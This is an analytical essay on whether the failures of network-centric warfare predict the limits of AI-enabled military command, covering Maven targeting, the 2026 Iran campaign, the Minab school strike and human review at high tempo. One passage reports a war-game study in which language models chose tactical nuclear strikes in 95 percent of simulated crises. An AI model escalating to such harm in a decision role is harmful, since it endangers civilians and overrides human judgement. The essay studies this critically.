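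Human sources did no better. The war opened with four 2,000-pound bombs and up to 40 cruise missiles on a farm near Baghdad, where an informant had said Saddam Hussein was in a bunker. There was no bunker, and Saddam appeared on television days later. The attack killed one civilian and wounded 14. A Pentagon source said that haste had also kept planners from adequately estimating the danger to civilians for all of the leadership strikes. The military also failed to learn from its misses during the war. A senior official at Central Command, which ran the war, called the damage assessment process "broken" because it could not keep up with the pace of operations. Shortening the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, does little good if the military can't reliably find the target or check the result.

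### An enemy among civilians

After Baghdad fell, commanders lacked a different kind of information than before. Insurgents wore no uniforms and did not mass armoured vehicles, and roadside bombs were a leading cause of American deaths. A drone could film a man digging beside a road at night, but the film would not show whether he was burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, whether his neighbours knew him, or what it would take for them to tell an American patrol what they knew. Commanders also needed to know whether the local police chief worked for a militia and which tribal leader could keep a promise. Sensors could not collect such facts, and people who didn't trust the patrols would not volunteer them.

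Networks helped soldiers track suspicious cars and trace whom the drivers met, but MIT Technology Review expected old-fashioned tips to matter more. Troops on a network may also all share the same wrong picture. The Lexington Institute's *Technology Lessons from Iraq* warns that for troops who don't know the local language and culture, "the network is just a fast way of disseminating misconceptions".

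The theory's final step, from effective missions to victory, also held up poorly. The insurgents lost most of their firefights but found new recruits. Killing them faster could reduce attacks for a while, but it did not settle who should govern Iraq, which was much of what the war was now about. The theory can fairly be judged on the occupation as well as on combat, because the Office of Force Transformation extended it to stability operations in 2005, when the insurgency was well under way.

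### Did the network fail, or the policy?

A better defence of network-centric warfare is that the occupation of Iraq failed because politicians made decisions that no data link would have corrected. In May 2003 the American occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi army, which left several hundred thousand men with military training and no pay. Before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had told the Senate that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, but Rumsfeld's deputy dismissed the figure.

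This is largely right, but faith in technology contributed to the low troop numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, the new digital systems led many in the Pentagon to believe that a far smaller force could fight the war. Stuart Johnson of the National Defense University described the basic idea of transformation as substituting information for mass. This worked for defeating the Iraqi army, but an occupation needs people to stand guard, and information is a poor substitute for them. Human Rights Watch found that Iraqi forces had abandoned "staggering quantities" of arms and ammunition, far more than the invading troops could secure, and insurgents made bombs from some of it.

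Rumsfeld also wanted a small force because he disliked nation-building and expected to leave soon. He was less naive about Afghanistan than some of his admirers. Biddle quotes him as saying he did not expect to "run around with a cookie mold and repeat this". Technology probably made a small invasion force look sufficient, which it was, and made it easier to neglect what that force would do next, though the neglect was a political choice.

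### The machines that never arrived

During the wars, the Army was trying to build a force around the strong promise. Future Combat Systems was to be a family of new manned and unmanned vehicles, sensors and weapons, all on one network. Its designers reasoned that a crew that knew where the enemy was could avoid heavy fire and would need less armour. Its vehicle could then be much lighter than a 64-tonne tank, and cargo planes could carry it to war. In 2004 the Army expected the programme to cost more than $100 billion, to need at least 31 million lines of code and to be ready by 2014.

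Johnson pointed out at the time that if the network broke down, the Army would be left with small vehicles that were easier to destroy. Marcone's men were in heavy tanks when they were surprised at Objective Peach, and in lighter vehicles they could have fared worse. Cebrowski replied that heavy tanks only shift the vulnerability to the long fuel convoys they need, which an enemy can attack.

By 2009 the estimated cost had risen to about $160 billion. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, cancelled the vehicles that year, saying that their design, which relied on information to make up for thinner armour, did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army had spent nearly $20 billion. In a 2012 review, RAND faulted the Army for setting ambitious requirements before it knew whether the technology could meet them.

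The Joint Tactical Radio System had a humbler aim, to replace the services' many incompatible radios with a single family that software could adapt to any network. This was physically difficult, because a radio that does everything needs more power, gives off more heat and takes up more room than one that does a single job. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled the version for ground vehicles, after some $6 billion and 14 years of work on the wider programme. By then the Army had cut its planned purchase from about 86,000 sets to about 10,000, which sharply raised the price of each one. Blue Force Tracker, which was installed in Marcone's tank just before the invasion, did a small part of the same job and worked.

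### Second thoughts

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the head of US Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff to stop using the terms and concepts of "effects-based operations". In this method, planners started with the change a commander wanted in the enemy's behaviour and worked back to the actions that should produce it. They mapped the enemy's army, economy and leadership as connected systems and looked for points where the effects of an attack would spread. The method was closely related to network-centric warfare, which was supposed to supply the knowledge it needed.

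Mattis objected that the method required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could obtain and assumed that planners could predict how societies and leaders would react. He still thought it useful for closed systems such as a power grid, where an engineer can work out what happens when a substation fails. He still accepted the use of networks but rejected the belief that enough data would make an enemy predictable. Kamradt and MacDonald had raised the same doubt ten years earlier.

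Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution had made a similar distinction about technology. In 2000 he forecast progress in 29 kinds of military technology over the next two decades, predicting that computing would advance at a revolutionary pace while most sensors, vehicles and weapons would improve more slowly. In 2018 he judged that his forecasts had held up fairly well. He was assessing his own work, and "revolutionary" is vague enough to allow a generous score. But the pattern matches what happened in the Shah-i-Kot valley, where the Americans could send enemy positions around the world in seconds but did not know where all the al-Qaeda fighters were.

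## What AI-enabled command and control claims and what it has done

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones collected more video than analysts could watch. The gap has since widened. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon now wants AI to do much of this reviewing and to help commanders decide how to act on what it finds.

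### From information to decisions

Defence officials call the goal decision superiority, or "decision advantage", and it requires more than the older goal of information superiority. A headquarters with film of every road in a province may know more than its enemy, but if its staff need two days to find the truck that matters, the enemy can still move first. To have decision superiority, the staff must also interpret the film correctly and choose a good response in time.

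Rumsfeld's planners already used the phrase in 2003. The new claim is that software would do some of the interpreting and suggest some of the choices. This is a larger promise than delivering data, and it is harder to check. It is easy to time how quickly a network delivers a report, but judging whether a decision was better requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which in war is usually guesswork.

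The main effort is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which the Pentagon started in 2019 to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. In 2023 it added a C, for Combined, to the name to bring in allies. Officials first promoted JADC2 as a way to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes the more modest aim of ending "swivel chair" work, where an analyst reads data off several screens and types it into another system.

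Other official language is still ambitious. The Pentagon's AI office says CJADC2 will give commanders "a clearer picture of the current situation in the fog of war". On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record (a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget). In his memo, which CSIS quotes, he wrote that the department should "establish AI-enabled decisionmaking as the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2.

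### A strike in the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone footage automatically. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, now covers most of the kill chain. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number doubles every six months. A strike goes roughly like this:

1. Drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents come in and appear on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
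2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. Staff check the labels, and decide which objects are lawful targets and which matter most.
4. Software ranks the aircraft or other weapons available, using such things as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Staff watch the result on the same feeds and record the damage.

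Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

The third step requires understanding. In October 2019 American special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it.

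Large language models let an analyst question the system in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections made at different times. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also ask for lists of targets by type, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a damage report.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, says the models also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Kamradt and MacDonald thought technology could rarely do that. A language model can suggest what an enemy intends, but it works from much the same reports that were available before, and CSIS cites no test of how often the suggestions are right.

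The model inside Maven has been Claude, made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court in response.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

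The most impressive measure of Maven's benefits comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers and software developers worked in 90-day cycles, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

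A hundredfold cut in staff is so large that there would still be a gain even if the comparison greatly overstates it. But Probasco was studying how the Army developed the system, and does not say how many targets either cell handled, how long each took or how many were wrong. The 2003 cell was also working in a real war, and some of its staff may have done jobs that an exercise doesn't require. An efficient cell can also still choose the wrong target, as the 50 quick strikes on Iraq's leaders showed.

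Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, but the exercises did not demonstrate this rate. If 20 people split the work equally, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times later repeated, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it was right less than 30 percent of the time. The software has improved since then, and staff are supposed to catch its mistakes. But camouflage is still a problem, as it was when al-Qaeda's fighters used it in the Shah-i-Kot valley. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are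 camouflaged.

### Where the time goes

In March 2026 Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, gave a rough explanation of why the savings are so large. He said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and only 3 percent analysing it.

If a job takes 100 minutes, 97 to gather data and three to analyze it, and software makes only the gathering ten times faster, the job now takes 97/10 + 3 = 12.7 minutes. The analyst finishes about eight times faster (100/12.7 ≈ 7.9), but analysis has risen from 3 percent of the job to 24 percent. Even if the data arrived instantly, the job would still take three minutes, so faster gathering alone can make it at most about 33 times faster than it was originally.

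An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. If those figures multiply, the total is fiftyfold, and our 100-minute job would take two minutes, less than the analysis alone used to take. The official may have meant targets per day, which a headquarters can also increase by adding people, and Cukor's percentages are only an estimate. But if they are right, a single analyst could work fifty times faster only by also spending less time thinking or handing some of the thinking to the software.

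### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, which gave Maven a much harder test than any exercise. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The count passed 11,000 by 28 March, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and the White House put it at more than 13,000 after 38 days. (Boot, in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, gives 13,000 as the American and Israeli total for the first month, so the figure may include some Israeli strikes.)

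A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had more time than that, because many teams work at once and planners can choose targets long before a war starts. If 50 teams shared the day's targets equally, each would have 72 minutes per target. However the work is divided or scheduled, giving each target an hour of one person's attention takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. A second opinion on each target doubles that.

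Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI was helping his leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The early results seemed to support him. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces had by then hit about 5,500 targets, and hit about 7,500 more over the next four weeks.

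Iran kept firing as well. By the time the fighting stopped on 8 April, it had launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Iran had also destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars. Boot notes that the common Iranian drone costs about $35,000 and is small, easy to hide and quick to launch. A system that has to detect targets before it can help strike them is poorly suited to countering such drones.

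In June the two governments signed a memorandum and opened talks in Switzerland (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026), but fighting resumed in July. Trump reimposed a blockade on Iranian ports, and Iran attacked American bases with drones and declared that the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, was closed again. That month Cooper reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted.

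According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to cross the strait by late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes. The first day's strikes had killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had succeeded him and the government had survived. The United States had no settlement, and the strait was effectively under blockade.

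### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The site had once been part of a military base. Central Command preliminarily concluded that American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably resulted from ordinary human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on later reporting by the Los Angeles Times, blames faults in the military's target databases and a missed note that identified the building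 as a school.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven played a larger role. According to their account, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among its recommended targets. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) had reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically reduced the office that Congress created for this work.

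These explanations mostly fit together. An old record contained a false fact, the software may have used it in making a list, and people approved the list. The military has made this sort of mistake without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and on databases that had the embassy in the wrong place.

The main disagreement is about whether Maven made the mistake harder to catch. Bloomberg's sources described something close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They also said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Someone might have noticed the school in those hours, or they may only have been spent copying and pasting. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision. That is probably true,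 but it doesn't show how carefully that person checked. More automation could also help. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a human.

The Pentagon's investigation might resolve this. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July, but it was still secret in late November.

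### What the Pentagon has yet to build

Maven is only one part of CJADC2, and the rest is much less advanced. In April 2025, GAO found that after more than five years the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. Officials at several of the commands that direct military operations could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Excessive secrecy rules kept units from sharing data, but the leaders of CJADC2 said that fixing such problems was beyond their purview. GAO also reported successes in individual experiments. Central Command said that one set of tools let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Another let planners see immediately whether they could supply a proposed operation.

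The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is a separate attempt to give units in the field better information and mobile command posts. It has four layers: applications, a common store of data, computing equipment, and radios and satellite links. The Army asked for about $3.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2026. Nearly 90 percent was for computing equipment, radios and satellite links, according to figures in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). That share suggests that the "stubborn last mile" remains a large part of the problem.

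The Army has learned something from Future Combat Systems. It is buying commercial equipment where it can, has two competing software prototypes, and changes its requirements after soldiers try the systems. In a test in early 2026, its evaluators judged the communications links resilient but noted that the test had not stressed them to full capacity. They planned to examine next how the system works when connections are poor or an enemy blocks them. A larger trial under combat-like conditions followed in the summer.

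In November, *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) presented the programme as a "revolution" in how the Army makes decisions. Two of the three writers are generals who helped design the programme. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Equipping the first division costs more than $1 billion, so equipping 11 at that price would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or upkeep. GAO found in August that the Army had not estimated the programme's full cost and had no schedule showing which units would get the equipment after fiscal year 2027.

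## Whether the earlier record counts against AI

The generals who call the Army's new command system a revolution are reusing a word that officials attached to precision weapons and networks in the 1990s. Several officers and defence writers have noticed the resemblance, and warn that the new promises may turn out like the old ones. Written out as an argument, their warning has four steps:

1. Proponents of network-centric warfare promised a clear view of the battlefield and quick victory, and did not deliver them.
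2. They failed for lasting reasons, which lie in war and in military organisations and not just in the technology of the time.
3. AI-enabled command faces the same reasons.
4. People should therefore discount what its proponents claim.

Few of the people who give this warning defend every step, and they draw quite different lessons from it.

### Who gives the warning

H. R. McMaster made an early version of this argument in 2015, when he was the Army general in charge of planning its future forces. According to a summary by the Modern War Institute at West Point, he called the belief that new technology will bring fast, cheap victory from a distance a "vampire fallacy" because it "seems impossible to kill". He traced it from the bombing theories of the 1920s to the RMA, and objected that it "confuses targeting enemy organizations with strategy". Strikes can disrupt an enemy and still embolden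 it if no ground force is there to compel an outcome. An Army general has reasons to favour ground forces, and McMaster was criticising the RMA rather than AI, but his point applies to any method of choosing targets faster.

The Air Force pilot Zach Hughes comes closest to making the whole argument. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020), he calls network-centric warfare a "cautionary tale" and predicts that AI will add to the fog of war. He expects militaries to ask more of each person, machines to misread human intentions, decisions to speed up, and deception to become easier.

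In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) draw a different lesson from history. They imagine a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2040 looking back on how the military wasted AI, and base the story on General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the Army in the 1990s. They think Sullivan's ideas were sound but the bureaucracy delayed the change by a generation. They want the military to reorganise itself so that it can use AI well, which is nearly the opposite of expecting less from AI.

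Robbin Laird, a defence analyst, argues in *From Revolution to Reality* (2026) that the technologies of the RMA worked but that the theories built on them underestimated how enemies adapt. Four days later, in *Who Really Commands?* (2026), he wrote that networked war without AI behind it is "a concept without operational reality".

Others reach similar conclusions without naming network-centric warfare. Maggie Smith and Jason Atwell, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2022, found little evidence that JADC2 could achieve its goals. John Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic bombing failed again in the Iran war, even with AI's help.

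### What failed, and in which kind of war

Defenders of network-centric warfare can reply that it was a theory of combat, and that critics judge it by the outcome of occupations. This reply defends the promise that networked forces would fight faster and better, but not the promise that they would see clearly, because American forces lacked crucial information during combat at Shah-i-Kot and Objective Peach, and in the strikes on Iraq's leaders.

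In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) draw a comparison with a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. Precision weapons, they note, rose from 8 percent of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War to 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the second war was much harder to end.

### A bad idea or an unfinished one

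Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues in his book *The Kill Chain* (2020) that the Pentagon never really built the network. Passages reproduced in Isegoria's *They were simply new versions of old things* (2022) describe the Air Force's F-22 and F-35A fighters, which came from the same company but could not directly exchange basic targeting data, so one pilot had to read it to the other over the radio, like the F-15 pilots without Link 16. Brose blames a market in which companies earned more from closed systems. In an earlier essay, which Al Majalla reprinted as *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, he says Washington spent heavily on newer versions of old platforms. MITRE's *Battle Networks, Innovation and Kill Chains for the Future Fight* (2021) adds that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for building kill chains across the services.

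If Brose is right that nobody has yet tried the idea properly, the episode is weak evidence about AI. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* points out that he relies mainly on anecdotes. He also works for Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons of the kind he recommends. The Pentagon did try to build networks, such as the $6 billion Joint Tactical Radio System. Wong (2020), in *Book Review*, notes that Harris, a company that had wanted the contract, meanwhile spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious radio, which became standard in the Army and Marine Corps. At least a modest network was affordable, then, and the Pentagon's mistake was partly that it asked for too much.

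If network-centric warfare was an unfinished idea rather than a bad one, its failures should cluster where links were missing or broken and disappear where the links worked. Objective Peach, where the relays were at fault, fits that pattern fairly well. Shah-i-Kot does not, because the sensors missed the enemy, and neither do the strikes on Iraq's leaders, which relied on information that was wrong or too vague. A better network would probably have prevented some of these failures but not others.

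Ukraine offers a newer test. Real Clear Defense's *Modern War Demands a Data-Centric, Cloud-Based Command and Control Architecture* (2026) urges the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine's command system, which has been used in combat for years. But Air Force Times' *The Pentagon wants decision advantage. Is that enough?* (2026) reports that small-unit leaders there have had plenty of information but were still uncertain, especially when jamming cut them off. Both armies watch the front with drones, and neither has won quickly. Anyone who still calls the idea unfinished ought to say what a finished network would look like and what result would then count against it, because otherwise no result could show that the idea had failed.

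### Sorting the flood of information

AI could relieve the overload that headquarters suffered in 2003, because it sorts information that earlier networks only delivered. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes that software condense both the reports going up to commanders and the guidance going down to units. Maven's labour savings suggest that such sorting works, at least for assembling data.

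But the load may increase again. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde quote the historian Martin van Creveld, who observed that the military bought computers to manage its information, and the computers then produced far more of it. Hughes notes that bombers once needed nearly a dozen crew and now need two, who have more to do. Commanders may likewise use the time that faster software saves to work through more targets rather than to think more.

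Sorting also requires someone to decide what matters. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose work Georgia Tech summarises, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using the data to infer something unknown, such as whether a lorry is carrying a missile. Judgement means deciding how to act given one's goals and values.

Suppose software gives a 90 percent chance that the lorry is a missile launcher and a 10 percent chance that it is carrying water. Call the harm of letting a launcher escape *E* and the harm of bombing a water lorry *W*. On average, striking does less harm than waiting if 0.1 × *W* is less than 0.9 × *E*, or *W* is less than nine times *E*. Better software might raise the 90 percent to 95, which would raise the limit to 19 times. But however good the prediction gets, the commander cannot learn from it how large *W* is, because that depends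 on the law, on who else is on the road and on what the war is for.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) describes AI as a less expensive form of statistical prediction. It concludes that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that both may be scarce in war. Models have since been applied to planning as well. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff. A language model will also suggest a value for *W* if asked. Any list that ranks targets by importance already contains such values, whether or not a person chose them.

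So prediction and judgement are harder to separate than they were in 2022, but there is still reason to keep people making the judgements. Arquilla describes 21 simulated crises in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 make the decisions. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Staff who use Maven are not handing over decisions of that kind, and a model might behave differently in a real crisis. Still, it would be rash to adopt a model's values just because its predictions are good.

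### Jamming, hacking and missing links

As Russia prepared to invade Ukraine in February 2022, modems that connected users across Europe to the KA-SAT satellite stopped working, and parts of Ukraine's defence establishment lost their communications. Smith and Atwell think a corrupted software update was the most likely cause. They take the outage as a warning about JADC2, because a single system that connects everything can fail everywhere at once. CSIS (2021) points out that even partial disruption of a battle network can have significant effects.

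In *The Siren Song*, Metrick shows how small delays matter using the example of a missile that flies at Mach 6 towards a target 1,000 nautical miles away, which moves every 20 minutes on average. The flight takes about 15 minutes. If sending data and getting approval adds five minutes, the strike fails more than half the time, but if it adds only one, the strike succeeds more than three-quarters of the time. Metrick concludes that units should manage with as little data as possible, because Chinese doctrine aims at breaking American networks. A supporter of AI could use the same numbers to show how valuable faster staff work is, as long as the communication links keep working.

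Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2020, feared that JADC2 would become "Net-Centric Warfare 2.0". They proposed giving local commanders their own planning software, so that the commanders could keep working when communications failed and coordinate again when the links came back. They supported the proposal by comparing how China and the United States handled the first months of Covid-19. That comparison is poor evidence about war, but the engineering logic of the proposal is sound without it.

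Ukraine has since shown that AI can sometimes replace a communications link altogether. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes drones whose operator marks a target on the screen before the drone flies into Russian jamming. Software then tracks those pixels from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target. In network-centric warfare, combat power was supposed to come from the connection, but these drones can finish an attack without one. This solution suits Maven much less well, because Maven is useful mainly for combining feeds from many distant sources. A headquarters that loses those feeds can still run the software, but only on old data.

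### What human checks achieve at high tempo

Pentagon officials answer most worries about mistakes by saying that a person makes the final decision. Hughes doubted in 2020 that this would be a decisive check. He argued that hypersonic missiles or drone swarms may leave so little time that human approval becomes "a foregone conclusion". Planners of a bombing campaign usually have more time, but a large number of targets can have a similar effect.

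Suppose, using invented figures, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 2 percent of them are wrong. A careful staff that catches three-quarters of the 20 mistakes lets five through. If the software instead proposes 5,000 targets to the same staff, there are 100 mistakes, and if the hurried staff catches only a quarter of them, 75 get through. The number of targets has risen fivefold and the number of wrongful strikes fifteenfold, although the software is no less accurate. The software's accuracy rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe the whole process is.

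Time alone isn't enough, because the person checking also needs information the software did not use. An officer who checked the school at Minab against the same outdated record would have confirmed the mistake, however long he looked. Arquilla complains that nobody compared the record with recent satellite images. Staff also need separate information to detect deception. Hughes cites engineers who used a few daubs of paint to make a vision algorithm identify a small turtle as a rifle. Vision software has improved since 2020, but an enemy who learns which features it relies on can still build a decoy, and staff who see only the software's label will not notice.

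Brose replies that people are an imperfect standard. He expects machines to become better than "a scared 19-year-old" at telling tanks from other vehicles. He is probably right about tanks, but recognising the vehicle was not the hard part of the Barisha raid.

Training could make human checks better or worse. According to Laird, the defence writer Murielle Delaporte argues that officers will stop thinking critically if exercises reward them for following the machine. An exercise could instead include false targets and count how many the staff reject at different speeds, which would be far more informative than an assurance that a human is in the loop.

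### Two readings of the Iran war

Some observers think the campaign against Iran has already settled the argument in AI's favour. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the campaign made clear that AI is "at the heart of American warfighting". Global Security Review's *Signals of a New Revolution* says Maven strongly signals a new revolution in military affairs, though it is not yet one. The Al Habtoor Research Centre calls the first quarter of 2026 a strategic turning point and writes of "autonomous algorithmic kill chains", which overstates the autonomy, since people approved the strikes.

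Arquilla considers the same campaign another failed attempt to win by bombing. His examples range from Korea and Vietnam to Iraq, with a partial exception for Serbia in 1999, where 78 days of air strikes contributed to the withdrawal from Kosovo. He also says that each Iranian target received less than three minutes of consideration, but he calculates this by dividing a day by 500 targets, which assumes that one person handled them all in turn.

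These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the enthusiasts mostly describe how fast and how widely American forces used AI, while Arquilla describes what the bombing achieved. If bombing rarely wins wars by itself, the outcome in Iran is evidence against relying on bombing and only weak evidence against AI. Arquilla praises the use of AI in Ukraine's drones and in a 2019 war game at Fort Benning, where a small force with AI-run reconnaissance beat a much larger one.

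AI may still have made the poor strategy more tempting. A government that can hit 1,000 targets on the first day may find it easier to believe that the enemy will give in, much as networks helped make a small invasion force look sufficient in 2003. Nobody has shown that this happened in Washington in 2026, but the danger is plausible, and better targeting software would increase it.

### Choosing the comparison

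Even if every reason carried over, network-centric warfare would be only one case. Someone who knows nothing about military technology might give any new system an even chance of working as promised. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such guesses, puts the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* cases at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One failure lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, and one success after that returns it to 1/2. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which cases one counts, and critics can find failures if they look for them.

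British radar is the obvious success to add. Before the Second World War, Britain built a chain of radar stations and connected it to the headquarters that directed its fighters. Grossman and Goldman stress that the procedures around the radar mattered as much as the radar did. In one procedure, the "Tizzy angle", a controller drew a line on the map between the fighters and the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle to the line. If both flew at the same speed, their paths met. This method raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the bombers' altitude was known, and saved several minutes.

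France experimented with radar in the same years but got much less from it. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, blame France's failure to settle on one line of development and fit radar into its plans for fighting. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (2023), they credit Britain's success to politicians, scientists and officers who agreed on what was wrong with existing defences. The contrast supports Brose, since similar technology succeeded in one organisation and failed in another. But radar's task was easier than Maven's, because it only had to find aircraft, and everyone knew what the bombers intended.

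Some networks did roughly what their users wanted, even in the wars that critics cite. In Iraq from 2007, the National Security Agency's Real Time Regional Gateway combined intercepted signals with material from raids and reports from the ground. Grossman and Goldman say it cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes, though Goldman works for the agency. Laird describes Rover, a receiver that soldiers improvised from laptops and shop-bought electronics so that controllers on the ground could watch a drone's video.

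The failures are at least as easy to find. During the Vietnam War, American computers processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply lines. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde judge that project mildly successful at best, and say the enemy easily fooled it. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (Jensen et al., 2023) says failures outnumber successes among such technologies, but gives no count.

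O'Hanlon's 29 forecasts come closer to a fair sample, because he chose the technologies before anyone knew the results. But in Brookings' *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he graded technical progress, and a technology can progress quickly without improving a commander's understanding or winning a war.

### How much to discount each claim

The record of network-centric warfare gives almost no reason to doubt that AI can speed up command and control. Networks did make forces faster, and the evidence from Maven suggests that AI does too. The exact multiples deserve suspicion because they come from exercises and from officials with a stake in the results, but that problem is unrelated to network-centric warfare.

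The discount applied to claims that AI will improve understanding should depend on the question. Radar and Link 16 were good at locating objects that moved in the open, and AI should be better still. Earlier systems were much worse at finding hidden fighters and revealing what people intended. AI can help by analyzing interrogation reports and other text that those systems could only pass along, but someone must first collect the facts, and AI can misinterpret them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing or corrupted. Claims that AI will reveal an enemy's plans therefore deserve a large discount until someone tests them on cases where the plans later became known.

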